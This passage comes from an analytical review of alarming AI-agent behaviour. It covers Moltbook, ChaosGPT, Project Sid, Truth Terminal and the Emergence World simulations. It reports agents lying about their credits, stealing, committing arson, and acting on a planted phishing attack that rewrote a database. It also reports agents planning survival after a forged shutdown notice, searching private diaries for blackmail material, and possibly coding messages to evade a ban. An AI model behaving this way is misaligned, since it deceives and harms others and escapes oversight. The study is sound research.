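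*Form Without Function* used the same statistic on the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Ninety-nine of them were irregular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.7 or more. Their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types like that, and these were scripts that worked in bursts and then paused. The comparison with Li's analysis isn't exact, since only this one included comments, but it shows that automated accounts can be very irregular.

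Zhang and colleagues report that activity across the whole forum peaked during North American and European business hours, which they read as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. This seems more robust than a score for each agent, because it doesn't depend on cut-offs. But an agent running on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid, so activity could follow business hours even if owners never mentioned Moltbook to their agents.

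Even if the timing scores were accurate, irregular posting would suggest only that a person had intervened, not what the person had asked for. A request to see what's new on Moltbook would disrupt the posting schedule as much as a request for a manifesto. Regular posting wouldn't rule out steering either, because the persona prompt is in the context at every heartbeat, and an operator can add a daily insult to humanity to the checklist. Li acknowledges that an operator may have promotional posts published on a regular schedule.

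Li's claim that a human prompted the first consciousness post goes beyond the evidence. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studied about 47,000 posts from the first three days, had called the question of who wrote what "fundamentally ambiguous". Li tried to resolve this ambiguity but mostly failed. People could steer posts in several ways, and some certainly did, but the share of alarming posts they steered remains unknown.

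### Did the agents influence one another?

If people didn't write a hostile post, other agents might have inspired it. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting influence between agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar numbers, and tracked how the numbers for each agent's posts changed over time.

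The researchers tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided an agent's history into batches of ten posts and picked out the top and bottom 30% of each batch by votes. If the agent was learning, its next batch should move closer to the top posts and away from the bottom ones. On average it did neither, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The test is less decisive than it sounds because more than half of all posts on Moltbook received no upvotes, so the difference between top and bottom must have been close to arbitrary in many batches.

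In a second test, Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on than the earlier posts were, and the results were largely the same for random posts from the same day. They call this interaction without influence, and suggest that an agent's topics depend on its model or initial prompt. The matter isn't settled, because Brach and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that agents do shift towards content that gets upvotes.

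Both tests measure lasting change in an agent's own posts, so they would miss an agent that reads a feed full of manifestos, writes one in reply and returns to its usual subjects at the next heartbeat. Something like this happened on a small scale in Zhang and colleagues' data, where 4.9% of responses to attack posts went along with them, 7.5% warned against them or reported them, and 17% treated them as philosophy.

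To plot together, for example by building a private language, agents would have to answer one another, agree on terms and use them again the next day. Li found that only about 1% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions, and the other two studies that measured this found 3.3% and 4.1%. On human platforms the figure is 22% or more. *Form Without Function* reports that 91% of authors never commented in their own threads.

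## How do persona files and instructions lead an agent to preach, plot or insult?

A persona prompt affects what an agent posts by changing the character whose words the model is continuing. If a model holds a distribution over possible speakers, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed, the chance of a hostile post is an average over those speakers:

$$P(\text{hostile}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{context}) \, P(\text{hostile} \mid c)$$

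Here $c$ stands for a character that fits the context. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two characters fit, a helpful assistant that writes one hostile post in a thousand and a contemptuous machine that writes one in five. If a bland persona file gives the machine 1% of the weight, about 0.3% of the agent's posts will be hostile. Adding a line that raises the machine's weight to 10% increases that share to about 2.1%. The line needn't mention hostility to cause this sevenfold increase, and about 98 posts in 100 will still look ordinary.

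Each post becomes part of the context for the next. By Bayes' rule, one hostile post raises the machine's weight from 10% to about 96%, which gives the next post a 19% chance of being hostile. Even with the bland file, a single chance hostile post would raise the weight from 1% to 67%. Real models are more complicated, and training probably makes the default character harder to displace.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how OpenClaw returns the persona and memory files to the context on every turn. This makes a feedback loop possible, because the agent writes many of the memory notes itself. For example, a note about a manifesto that got forty replies can come back at every later wake-up. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an experiment with agents on Moltbook, each agent kept one session across wake-ups, with room for up to 200,000 tokens on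 some models. The experimenters also stopped the agents from editing their own SOUL.md, to prevent the kind of personality drift reported in the agent MJ Rathbun.

Other agents can also reinforce the role an agent is playing. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label hostile exchanges in a month of Moltbook data. Hostile comments made up 3.6% of comments under ordinary posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. When an early comment was hostile, the share of hostile replies rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. The earlier hostility may not have caused the later hostility, because some topics provoke quarrels. Most hostile comments also got no reply, so few agents received this encouragement.

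### Short lines in real persona files

OpenClaw's template combines the request for opinions with milder principles such as "be genuinely helpful" and "private things stay private", according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Some people who write their own files go further. The SOUL.md in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), modelled on OpenClaw's, contains the lines "You have opinions now. Strong ones." It forbids hedging and permits swearing "when it lands". A security study, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), includes a "Bold" persona told to challenge the status quo and answer warnings with "Life's too short to play it safe!"

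An agent could write a hostile post even though neither file contains an instruction to dislike anybody. This is reasoning, not a measured result. Suppose the agent replies to a thread about whether agents should obey their humans. A model would usually qualify its answer heavily, but a ban on hedging leaves only a flat yes or a flat no, and the flat no is the livelier post on a forum for machines. An instruction never to back down would take effect when another agent objects. The model would normally concede something, but under this instruction it would restate its position more sharply, and the sharper version would enter the context for the next reply.

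*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a study in which Polignano and colleagues gave an Italian-language model several roles, including a pirate and a political figure. The roles affected the model's reasoning and arithmetic as well as its tone. When asked for a square root, the model sometimes came close to the right answer as the pirate, and it made its largest error with the default prompt.

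In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was a bitter person who took out frustrations through cyberbullying, and asked how it would go about this. It described fake accounts and cruel comments on strangers' posts. When the researchers kept the prompt but shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern that goes with its default assistant character, it gave a mild explanation of why successful people can be annoying. The abuse therefore depended on the character the model was playing and not just on the prompt. But this is a selected example, and the prompt more or less asked for abuse.

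Milder personas have milder effects. *The Shadow Self* (2026) gave agents personas with no explicit harmful intent and measured how often they behaved in risky ways. The rate was 17.62% for personas such as "public-first" and "risk-averse", and 21.75% for personas such as "self-first" and "risk-tolerant". The largest difference between opposite personas was 8.75 percentage points, between "risk-tolerant" and "risk-averse". A few words of description therefore made a difference, but most of the risky behaviour occurred even with the cautious personas, so its main cause must have been something else, such as the model or the scenarios.

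### ChaosGPT: an order to destroy humanity

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an agent extremely hostile instructions and posted a video of the result on YouTube. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, an early open-source program that let a GPT model break a goal into steps and carry them out. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, its persona was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user chose "continuous mode", in which the agent keeps going until it has finished.

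ChaosGPT came up with the steps itself. It searched Google for the most destructive weapon, found the Soviet Tsar Bomba and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), it also started a second agent to help with the research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT's plan to deceive the second agent failed, and it went back to Google. It also resolved to manipulate people only by legal means, a limit that may have come from Auto-GPT's own instructions or the model's training. When VICE published its article, the only results were two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

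Some coverage made ChaosGPT sound like the instigator. BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* described it as reaching out to other AIs for "an alliance against humanity", which exaggerated one failed attempt to get research help. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* drew a better lesson, treating ChaosGPT as an example of the danger from people who give agents harmful goals.

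ChaosGPT tried another route when the first one failed, which is one sign of a goal, but its operator had supplied that goal. Nobody seems to have run the same software without the persona and the five goals, though there is little reason to expect that it would then have looked up nuclear weapons.

### Project Sid: twenty priests in Minecraft

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes simulations in which up to about 1,000 agents lived in the video game Minecraft. In one run with 500 agents, a religion spread. Altera had made 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and placed them all in one town. The report's sample persona prompt for a priest includes "You are determined to spread your faith" and describes him as good at connecting the church to other people's interests. A language model generated the other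 agents' personalities, including that of Nona, who is laid-back and avoids work.

The priests preached, as instructed. Some of their listeners took up the subject and carried it to other towns. The agents also developed interests that Altera hadn't assigned, such as environmental projects in one town and pranks in another.

It is hard to tell how many agents the priests converted. Altera counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert and any agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. An agent that told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert. Agents could move up this scale but not down, so the count could only rise or stay level. Altera reports that it was still rising after two hours.

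Altera's report describes the religion as a fixed doctrine that a designated group introduced. It warns that agents built on models trained on human knowledge can't show how social institutions arise from nothing. Press coverage was less careful. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* says the characters "suddenly" found religion, then mentions two sentences later that priests had seeded it. An MIT Technology Review article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own*, begins "Left to their own devices" and includes the religion among the results.

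Two less famous experiments in the same report are better evidence for the persona mechanism, because they compared results under different prompts. In one, 30 agents with identical personalities lived in a village and shared a one-sentence goal. When the goal was to create a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists. When it was to create an artistic village, some became curators and collectors. None of these roles appeared in both kinds of village.

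The other experiment put three "influencers" among 25 villagers who paid a 20% tax. With anti-tax influencers, the villagers voted for lower taxes and then paid less, about 9% in one run. With pro-tax influencers, they paid more. When Altera froze the law, payments hardly changed. The persona text of three agents had changed the behaviour of 25 others who never received it. On a forum, an agent with a bland persona file might write a strange post because of another agent's persona prompt.

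### Truth Terminal: a character from training data

Truth Terminal grew out of conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, set up in March 2024. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey had exposed one copy to a lot of talk about self-awareness and consciousness. A prompt took the other out of its assistant character and had it simulate a computer. In about a third of 9,000 conversations, the copies arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, they invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene image people used to shock each other on the early web.

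Ayrey wrote a paper about this religion with help from another copy of Claude. *Truth Terminal*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events, reports that he then fine-tuned a Llama model on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. The resulting model, Truth Terminal, began posting on X in June. Ayrey's instructions were therefore mostly in the training data, so nobody could remove them by deleting a file.

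In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes the model's training material as a corruption of his own chats. He says that when he first switched the model on, it talked the way he does, then told him it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad when he turned it off. He also says he picks among branches of the model's output and steers towards the novel ones. He had therefore selected at least some of what readers saw.

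In its first weeks on X, Truth Terminal didn't mention the goatse image. On 5 July it posted that it would get its information from 4chan, a notoriously crude forum, and began using related words. Three days later a user's question included the phrase "deep shitposts", and about three hours after that the model mentioned goatse by name. From then on, its posts described its mission as promoting the "Goatse Singularity".

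The investor Marc Andreessen talked with the agent that month and offered it money. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that it asked for "a CPU to call my own", funds for further tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October an X user told the agent about a new cryptocurrency named after one of its jokes. Ayrey asked whether it endorsed the coin, and it said yes twelve minutes later. The agent's holdings were soon worth over a million dollars.

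Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion* opens with the claim that an autonomous agent was about to become a crypto millionaire "all on its own", then adds "Or… not." The doubt was fair, since traders had made the coin and Ayrey had asked for the endorsement. The LessWrong account calls Truth Terminal a sleeper agent, meaning a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. That explanation seems unnecessary, because Ayrey had trained the model on texts about goatse, and crude words in its context made it more likely to produce similar text.

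Truth Terminal's requests for independence are harder to trace. The conversations about machine consciousness in Ayrey's material would make them more likely, but so would science fiction in Llama's original training data, and no one has compared Truth Terminal with a version trained without Ayrey's material.

Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God* (2025) calls Truth Terminal "egregiously misaligned" and says it has its own interests and values. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to an agent having its own goal, because the fixation lasted for months and didn't depend on a persona file. But the evidence comes almost entirely from one X account. Strange posts about goatse had earned the agent money and attention there, and its maker was choosing among its outputs. We don't know whether it would have pursued the Goatse Singularity during an unrelated task such as sorting email.

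The instructions behind Moltbook's Crustafarianism (the Church of Molt) are unknown, so it is unclear whether the agents came up with the religion on their own. The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* takes it as a sign that agents left alone tend towards religion, and contrasts it too sharply with Truth Terminal, which the article calls a human-designed experiment.

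### The evidence against the persona explanation

Feng and colleagues found that agents' posts on Moltbook hardly resemble their declared personas, which is evidence that persona prompts don't determine what agents post. Of the 148,335 agents in their data, 32,915 had a profile description of at least 50 characters, which they treated as the agent's declared persona. They measured how similar each post or comment was to its author's description, using the same kind of numerical comparison as Li, Li and Zhou.

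Some similarity arises by chance, so they also paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, and set a threshold that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. Among the real pairs, 11.03% of comments exceeded it but only 5.83% of posts, so by this measure posts matched their own author's description barely more often than a random agent's.

Agents' posts also became less like their personas over time. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. In a separate analysis of 9,214 agents, Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. For 71% of the agents, the later posts were less like the persona, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift in response to social rewards, although Li, Li and Zhou had found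 no sign that agents learned from votes.

Spam may account for part of these results. Automated messages for a token called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of all posts in the data, and Feng and colleagues don't mention removing them from the persona tests. These messages contain code for minting the token, so they wouldn't resemble any agent's persona. If the agents in the test posted as much spam as everyone else, and none of it passed the threshold, then about 13.6% of their other posts passed. Most of the spam appeared on or after 9 February, when many agents had been posting for a week or more, so it could also have caused some of the decline. Spam doesn't explain the low figure for comments as easily.

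A bigger problem is that the profile description isn't the persona file. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that SOUL.md stays on the operator's machine and Moltbook has no access to it. The public description may be a line the agent made up when it registered. The similarity measure also mostly reflects subject matter, while files like the ones above mostly describe manner. An agent with strong opinions and a ban on hedging could follow its file fully in a rant about databases and still score close to zero.

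MoltNet is evidence against the stronger claim in *When Agents Talk* that the owner's files determine an agent's topics as well as its manner. Topics probably depend more on the forum's feed and its shared instructions, which include the advice that "communities need participation to thrive" (quoted in *Form Without Function*). The weakening over time makes sense because the persona file stays the same length while posts, replies and notes accumulate around it.

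If we count a post that fits the persona as evidence of role-play, and also count one that doesn't fit by saying the context changed, then no post could be evidence against role-play. The persona explanation isn't worth much unless it predicts what an agent will do with a particular file. We have the files for ChaosGPT and the Minecraft priests, and the behaviour followed from them, but we don't have them for the "evil" account or almost any other alarming account on Moltbook. MoltNet gives us reason not to assume that a hostile post came from a hostile persona.

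To find out how a persona file affects an agent's behavior, an experimenter has to change the file and keep everything else the same. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* does this in its personality experiment, where all the agents run on the same model with the same heartbeat checklist and only SOUL.md differs. The difficulty is getting enough posts. The whole study has only thirteen agents, and the average agent in MoltNet's data wrote seven posts. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need roughly 4,700 posts with a persona line and as many without it to detect that the line had doubled Moltbook's early rate of anti-human posts, which was about 0.5%.

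## What explains the crimes and private language in the Emergence World simulations?

The Emergence World simulations keep the persona texts fixed and change the model. Emergence AI, a New York company, built simulated towns and left ten agents in each to run their own affairs for about two weeks. It published one study in May 2026 and another in September. Agents in some towns stole, punched each other and set fire to buildings. In the September study, agents also wrote messages that outsiders found hard to follow, which newspapers reported as a secret language.

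### Five towns with the same roles

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the May study, in which five towns ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same map of more than 40 places, the same live weather and news, the same catalogue of over 120 tools and the same ten roles, such as risk researcher, conflict mediator and community anchor.

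Each agent's system prompt listed four needs: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Energy drained constantly, and the prompt included a warning in capitals that the agent would die if its energy ran out. Recharging cost credits. An agent started with three and could earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who voted on a grant every few days. It could also ask for a gift, or steal. Another warning, under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", was that empty talk would use up energy and influence faster.

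Emergence says that it explicitly prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the texts in the paper's appendix are less firm. The prompt lists punching and intimidating, alongside kissing and hugging, as ways to "assert social dominance" and so restore the influence need, then adds that physical violence is criminal. It describes theft as illegal, risky and "not recommended". None of the five articles in the towns' starting constitution bans any of these offences. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, then adds "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", so a model reading it gets both a prohibition and a description of the characters for whom arson would be fitting.

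The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's web post about the study.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising when the run ended |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | All dead after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All dead within seven days, without casting a vote |
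| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crimes levelled off as seven agents died |

The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The crime totals for Gemini and Grok differ mainly because Grok's town ended early. Both towns had about 45 crimes a day while they lasted.

Other counts of the same crimes disagree with the table. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and a language model that classified every logged action flagged 600. The 600 is easier to explain, because the classifier also counted lies, failed attempts and an agent's note to itself that it had stolen something. Neither the paper nor the post reconciles 237 with the table's 352. The breakdown's caption limits it to punches, thefts and arson, but one agent's count includes an act of intimidation, so the definition seems inconsistent. The breakdown also lists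 28 fires set by an agent called Flora, while a later narrative in the paper gives 56, one more than the breakdown's total of fires for all ten agents. The broad contrast between the towns holds despite these discrepancies, but the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

The zero for Claude's town covers only punches, thefts and arson. When Akkil and colleagues checked what agents had said against the record of credits, they confirmed 18 lies in that town, more than in any other. In most of them, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would shut down without help. Angelo (2026) called Claude "the safest" in the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, though Akkil and colleagues say their results are not a ranking of models.

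### Mira and Flora

The most famous episode involves two agents, Mira and Flora. Every town had a Mira and a Flora because the roles were the same everywhere, but the pair with the long criminal record lived in the mixed town. Infobae's *El experimento más extraño con IA* (2026) sets the episode in the Gemini town. That can't be right for the run in the paper, because all ten agents in the Gemini town survived and the Mira in this episode did not. The confusion probably arose because Gemini 3 Flash ran both Mira and Flora in the mixed town.

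In Infobae's account, the two began to act as a couple and grew frustrated as their town deteriorated. They burned the town hall, a pier and an office tower. The paper attributes 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations to them. According to Emergence AI, Mira also started treating the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether posts on the town billboard could manipulate them. After the town's government and the relationship broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Tech Monitor quotes the company describing the vote as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate".

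Much of this follows from text that Emergence wrote. Mira's role was behaviour analyst, and its description begins "You run social experiments to understand and influence agent behavior." Mira was also meant to test trust and spread "strategic information", with the ultimate aim of modelling agents accurately enough to engineer what they do. Emergence presents the billboard tests as showing an awareness of the simulation's limits that it had not explicitly programmed. The role description mentions only agents, not humans, but the system prompt told every agent that there were many secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond". An agent told to experiment on others could easily extend its experiments from the town's residents to the people reading its billboard.

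Flora was the resource strategist, with instructions to control the flow of credits, make inaction expensive and, where useful, "destabilize rivals". This role suggests taxes and lobbying, perhaps theft, but not arson. The tool and its description introduced the idea of arson. The romance was prompted too, since the agents had instructions to hug, kiss and flirt and to show strong feelings physically. The menu of relationship types also included "romantic partner".

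The roles and tools don't explain why Flora and Mira did so much of the damage. The mixed town had a third Gemini agent, Anchor, with the same model and tools but a more combative role. Anchor was to "manufacture productive conflict", using physical confrontations among other methods. Yet it committed only three violations, while Flora committed 114 and Mira 102. Anchor was less active, but Flora still committed 13 times as many violations per action.

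The difference may come from what happened to the agents during the simulation. Every turn, the prompt included an agent's relationships, its memories and a list of core beliefs, called its soul, that overrode everything else. An agent that had burned a building and recorded it would start its next turn as a character who burns buildings. The same feedback occurs when an agent's own posts reinforce its persona. This explanation fits the case, but nobody has tested it by wiping Flora's memory halfway through.

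Mira's vote to delete itself is even harder to derive from the instructions. The towns could delete agents by ballot, but nothing in Mira's role points towards this, and the system prompt told all the agents that their ultimate goal was to live, thrive and find fulfilment. The vote is poor evidence of a drive to survive, whatever produced it. Infobae reports that Mira left Flora a farewell message about meeting again in the permanent archive. The message reads like the end of a tragic romance, and models' training data includes many of those.

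### What identical roles rule out

The roles were the same in every town, so they can't explain why Gemini's town had 683 crimes while Claude's had none and held 58 orderly votes.

The roles may still have contributed, since the same text can lead one model to commit crimes and have no effect on another. Kade, the risk researcher, broke rules in 3.6% of its actions in the Grok town and 0.07% in the mixed town, where it ran on Claude. An experimenter could measure what the roles added by rerunning the Gemini town with bland roles, and then again with an arson tool whose description didn't mention revenge or chaos. Emergence released its prompts, so outsiders could do this, but nobody seems to have published such a run.

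The comparison between models also has a small flaw. Each agent's prompt included the line "Your brain is powered by", followed by the name of its model. A Grok agent therefore knew it was Grok, and could have been influenced by the many opinions online about how Grok behaves as well as by Grok's training. Swapping the names would show whether this mattered.

Chance is a bigger worry, because the paper reports one run for each town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times with broadly the same outcome, but they don't say how many times or give the other results. If they are right, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the Claude and Gemini towns, though the size of that gap is much less certain.

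Having ten agents in each town helps less than it seems to, because they react to one another. In the Grok town, an agent punched Anchor at 18:25 on the first day and Anchor hit back within the minute. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that $n$ related ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between agents in the same town. If it were 0.5 (an invented figure), ten agents would give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The paper makes no causal claims about the models, and one published run per town would not be enough to support them.

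Emergence AI writes in its post that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, took up intimidation and theft in the town they shared with other models, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three actions by one Claude agent, Kade. After Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town, where it broke no rules. At the mixed town's rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in the Claude town, and none about 26% of the time ($e^{-1.33} \approx 0.26$), so Kade's clean record there could be chance. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so it also had less reason to retaliate. Kade's behavior looks more like retaliation against one arsonist than a change of norms, and the other Claude agent in the mixed town made no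 threats and stole nothing.

### The planted attacks in September

The September study, Emergence World 2, added deliberate provocations. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns that started on 29 June with the same ten agent profiles. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mix of models. Agents that spent 24 hours without credits were permanently removed. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the Grok town died out on the fourth day. It ran on a newer Grok than the May town, which had also collapsed early, so that first collapse was probably not due to chance.

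On day four, Emergence sent out phishing messages that offered free credits and linked to an outside page with ready-made code. A final wave put the code in the message itself. All ten agents in the Gemini town encountered the attack, and one used the code to rewrite the town's database and raise its own balance. Three days later it burned down the bank on the theory that the resulting error would create new money, an idea the attacker's page had more or less suggested.

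Anyone who saw only the log entry for that fire would think the agent was malicious. The page shows that the agent was acting on text somebody had put in front of it. Recognising the attack didn't protect the town. An agent identified it within minutes and residents received a warning, but the same agent later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

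On day ten, a forged notice from the town hall announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. Agents in every town reacted before anyone had checked the notice. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports that agents who believed in the shutdown explored ways of surviving deletion. That is accurate, but in Qubit's account, the Gemini agents imagined a parallel world that could hold copies of them and agreed to move there together at eight in the evening. The world didn't exist, and they didn't try to build it. They did pass six constitutional amendments, the first within 78 minutes, and a law on "holographic preservation and eternal legacy".

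An agent determined to survive would presumably want to know whether its refuge was real, but the Gemini agents behaved more like actors given a new plot. In the DeepSeek town, where the behavior looked less like acting, one agent established in under three hours that no shutdown law had passed and published the correction. Over the next five days, agents there still treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had debunked it. This looks more like poor memory or reasoning than a survival plan.

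On day 13, a new search tool, openly described as the result of a security breach, let agents read each other's private diaries. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, though one agent ran 140 of them. An agent in the Qwen town declared that integrity mattered more than curiosity, then searched others' papers six times for secrets and blackmail material. The GPT agents ran eleven searches, but none of these looked into another agent's notes. The agents' profiles were again identical across the towns, so either the model or chance must explain the difference.

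### The "secret language"

All eight towns developed their own jargon. Qubit reports that in each case one agent started using a phrase and others picked it up within days.

| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | What you do stays on record | 4,927 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An outside check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Putting your own name to a claim | 1,065 |
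| "clean null" | GPT | A verified finding of nothing | 863 |

Other messages were much harder to follow. A DeepSeek agent wrote that demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted. Antena 3's *„Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil* explains demurrage as a charge on shipping containers that stay too long, and finds the rest obscure. But economists also use the word for a charge on money that people hold without spending. The town had its own currency, so the agent may have meant that a tax on idle credits, together with everyone's memory of who had paid, would keep money moving. This is a guess, but if it is right, the message reads like an overwritten policy proposal.

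Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half the agents' messages became unintelligible to humans. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, based on the full report, explains that other language models, rather than people, judged whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. They rated 40% of messages in the Gemini town as unintelligible, 35% in the GPT town and 30% in the Claude town. La Nación's higher figures, such as 55% for Gemini, are peaks. Automatic judgments like these need checking. In Emergence's own May study, a classifier flagged 28 lies in the mixed town, but only 12 were confirmed.

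Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair and co-founder, reads the language as partly evasive. According to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), he told the journal Science that there is clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent than the company expected. Barkley also reports that the researchers said agents tried to conceal their activities. The written report is more careful, noting, according to The Insider, that shared jargon doesn't in itself show deliberate concealment. La Nación's headline, by contrast, said that the agents had invented a language to keep humans out.

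Compression explains some of the jargon. "Clean null" is quicker to say than "I searched properly and confirmed there was nothing to find", and colleagues in any workplace coin such terms. Exame mentions a case from 2017, when Facebook's negotiating chatbots drifted into a compressed, repetitive English.

Brevity doesn't explain the strangest sentences, some of which are longer than plain English would be. A Claude agent wrote of a paper that had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time. "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the agent probably meant that three reviews had improved the paper, which takes fewer words to say. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts that Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London who read transcripts for the Guardian, compared the style to *Finnegans Wake* and the Irish novelist Flann O'Brien. Agents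 read one another's messages and continue in the same style, so a mannered style could become more pronounced without any agent wanting to hide anything. To test this, Emergence could remove old conversations from the agents' context and see whether they returned to ordinary English.

If the agents were hiding something, their obscure language should cluster around forbidden subjects and increase after a new rule or a sign of monitoring. The best-known phrases don't fit this pattern well, because they concern signed claims, independent checks and permanent records, which are odd subjects for agents trying to hide something. The Mistral agents repeated their slogan nearly 5,000 times, yet La Nación reports that their town's share of unintelligible messages almost always stayed below 5%.

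One example does fit concealment, and it is a much better lead than the surreal metaphors, though it got less attention. Gazzetta's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports that after a ban on communicating with outsiders, Claude agents stopped using the word "contact" and coded their messages so that they could carry on in secret. The change followed a rule and concerned exactly what the rule forbade. Qubit also says that agents in the experiment discussed how to reach people outside the simulation. But Gazzetta quotes none of the coded messages and doesn't say who imposed the ban, and the word would also have disappeared if the agents had dropped the subject. To show concealment, Emergence would need messages in which a replacement term clearly meant contact and led to further attempts at it.

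Nitta's broader point, that people can observe agents without understanding them, doesn't depend on the agents intending to hide anything. SmarterArticles agrees with him on this, though it rejects most of the conclusions others drew from the study. A supervisor who can't follow a third of the messages has a problem even if the agents were only being literary.

Emergence has a commercial interest in these findings. According to Tech Monitor, it sells businesses agents and the systems that coordinate them. Its post on the May study ends with a call for "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software limits that are mathematically proven to hold. The September study mainly recommends relying on the surrounding system instead of the agent's judgement, and Qubit notes that the company's services follow the same logic. The recommendation may well be sound, since a software block on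 the arson tool would have prevented every fire in the towns, whatever the agents' motives.

The interest does give the company a reason to favour the more alarming reading when the evidence is ambiguous, as it did with Kade's thefts and the jargon. Its own staff wrote the May paper, and Exame notes that the September study has not been peer reviewed. No outside group appears to have repeated either study. Qubit says the September data are public, so other researchers could check what the Claude agents wrote after they stopped saying "contact".

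## Why do agents sound like machines from fiction when nobody asks them to?

An agent with a bland persona file can still write like a film villain. The usual explanation is that the language model imitates its training text, which contains many stories about machines that turn on people and many forum threads in which people complain, boast and pick fights. A "social network for AIs" resembles both, so a likely continuation is a forum post that sounds like a machine from fiction.

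Commentators offered this explanation as soon as Moltbook became famous. The Week's press roundup *Are AI bots conspiring against us?* includes the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who traced the bots' talk of religion, consciousness and power to social-media training data where those themes constantly appear. Lee is probably right about the source, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence, because nearly anything a language model writes resembles something people have written.

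### What the imitation hypothesis predicts

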